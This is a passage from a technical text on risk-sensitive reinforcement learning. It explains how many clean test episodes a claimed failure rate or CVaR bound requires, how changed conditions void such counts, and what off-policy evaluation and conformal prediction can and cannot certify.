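Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, also reduce the waste by keeping all 30 episodes in each batch, sorting them by total reward and giving the worse ones more weight. In six simulated robot tasks with obstacles, they report that moderate pessimism lowered the cost of accidents and raised the total reward. Without an explicit limit on costs, their agents trained 13% more slowly than PPO. The weighting suits frequent accidents better than rare ones because it emphasizes the extreme tail less than a low-level CVaR does.

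### How many clean episodes a claim needs

Suppose that an agent completes n independent test episodes without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, one therefore needs about 30,000 clean episodes. If each takes a minute, that is three weeks of continuous running on one robot. Any failure lengthens the test:

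| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit | Episodes for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

An agent that only just meets the target will usually fail a test that requires 30,000 episodes without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate has to be about 1 in 285,000. The tester must also set the rules beforehand. If a company tests 20 agents that each fail on average once in 10,000 episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck.

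The published trials are much smaller than this. One broken finger in 630 grasps gives an upper limit of 0.75% per grasp. The cliff task comes closer. The distributional planners had no falls in 10,000 rollouts (200 from each of 50 planning runs), which gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 per rollout. But if an occasional planning run recommends the dangerous route, the relevant sample is the 50 runs, and up to about 6% of runs could recommend it.

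Estimating CVaR takes even more care than estimating a failure rate, because CVaR depends on how bad the failures are. With 1,000 episodes, the estimate of the 1% CVaR is the average of the ten worst returns. This can be adequate for a smooth, thin tail. For example, the standard error is about 1.5 if returns are normal with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate is far from adequate when the tail contains a rare disaster. Suppose the return is 2, except that one episode in a thousand returns −998. The true 1% CVaR is then −98.

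| Disasters in 1,000 episodes | Probability | Estimated 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2 |
| 1 | 37% | −98 |
| 2 | 18% | −198 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −298 or lower |

Under the 3/n rule, as much as 0.3% of the probability could lie below the worst return seen in 1,000 episodes. That is 30% of the worst 1%, so a valid lower limit on the CVaR depends heavily on how bad an unseen outcome could be, and the test data don't measure that.

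### Why a change of conditions voids the count

A failure rate is an average over the conditions of the test. Suppose a robot fails on 5% of icy floors and never elsewhere, and one test episode in a thousand is icy. Its failure rate in the test is 1 in 20,000. A test of 30,000 episodes contains about 30 icy ones, and the robot has a 21% chance of completing all of them without failing. If it moves to a site where a tenth of the floors are icy, it fails once in 200 episodes, which is 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to establish.

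The 3/n calculation requires later episodes to come from the same distribution as the test episodes, and even small differences can matter. In the diabetes simulator, the same algorithm with the same settings led to severe episodes 4.2% of the time for one simulated adult and 1.4% for another.

Earlier trials also stop counting when the agent changes. Retraining produces a new policy with its own rare failures. Changing the walking robot's risk setting does the same, because each setting is a different policy that visits different states, so trials without failures in cautious mode are not evidence about bold mode. A designer who wants to change the setting during an episode has to test the switching too.

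When conditions vary, it helps to count the episodes in each condition separately. Thirty icy episodes without a failure give an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate on ice, so a separate count makes it clear how little evidence there is about ice. A tester can also sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weight the results by their real frequency. This greatly reduces the number of episodes needed if the tester knows which conditions are dangerous and how common they are.

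### Checks from recorded data

Without a simulator, and with a policy too risky to run, one can try to estimate its return distribution from episodes recorded under an older policy. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. Its basic form gives each recorded episode a weight, which is the product over all steps of

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

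The weighted share of episodes with a return at or below z estimates the probability that the new policy's return is at or below z. Repeating this for every z estimates the whole distribution, from which one can compute quantiles and CVaR without bootstrapping.

This requires the old policy's action probabilities, an unchanged environment, and records of everything that influenced both the old policy's choices and the outcomes. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. In long episodes, even a small difference between the policies leaves little usable data. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action, and the old policy took that action 90% of the time at each step. The table shows how many of 30,000 recorded episodes would match the new policy throughout, and what we could conclude if none of those episodes contained a failure.

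| Steps per episode | Matching episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate if none failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 20 | 3,600 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 50 | 155 | 1 in 50 |

The grasping experiments show that learning a policy from records also needs varied data. In simulation, Bodnar and colleagues found that no method could learn a reasonable policy from data collected by a nearly optimal one, while data from a less skilled exploratory policy worked better. An evaluator can avoid the long products of weights by fitting a distributional model to the records, but such a model bootstraps, which reintroduces the errors the check was meant to detect.

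Conformal prediction takes a different approach by correcting the agent's own prediction with a set of test episodes. Suppose that the network predicts a 1% quantile for the return from each starting state, and that 999 new episodes are available:

1. For each episode, compute the shortfall, which is the predicted quantile minus the actual return.
2. Sort the shortfalls and find the tenth largest.
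3. Subtract this number from every future prediction.

If the tenth-largest shortfall is 12, a prediction of −5 becomes −17. The return of a new episode is then at or above the corrected bound with probability at least 99%, however poor the network is. This requires only that the new episode and the 999 test episodes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They are exchangeable if they are independent draws under the same policy and conditions.

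The conformal guarantee is an average over starting states and over possible test sets. If 1% of starting states are dangerous, the bound could be wrong in every one of them and still meet the 99% target. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far outcomes can fall below the bound. For gamble B, a lower bound of 2 is valid at the 99% level, even though the remaining 1% of outcomes are −98. Conformal intervals can therefore correct a quantile but do not certify a CVaR.

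They also still need data. A 99% bound needs at least 99 test episodes, and with only 99 it depends on the largest shortfall. There is then a 37% chance that the bound's true coverage is below 99%. If the largest shortfall is the bound, about 300 episodes are needed to be 95% sure that its coverage is at least 99%, which matches the 3/n rule. For a bound that fails at most once in 10,000 episodes, the same confidence takes about 30,000. Recorded episodes from another policy can replace new ones if the evaluator weights them as in off-policy evaluation, but the result then depends on the same assumptions about action probabilities and overlap, and long episodes again leave few records with much weight.
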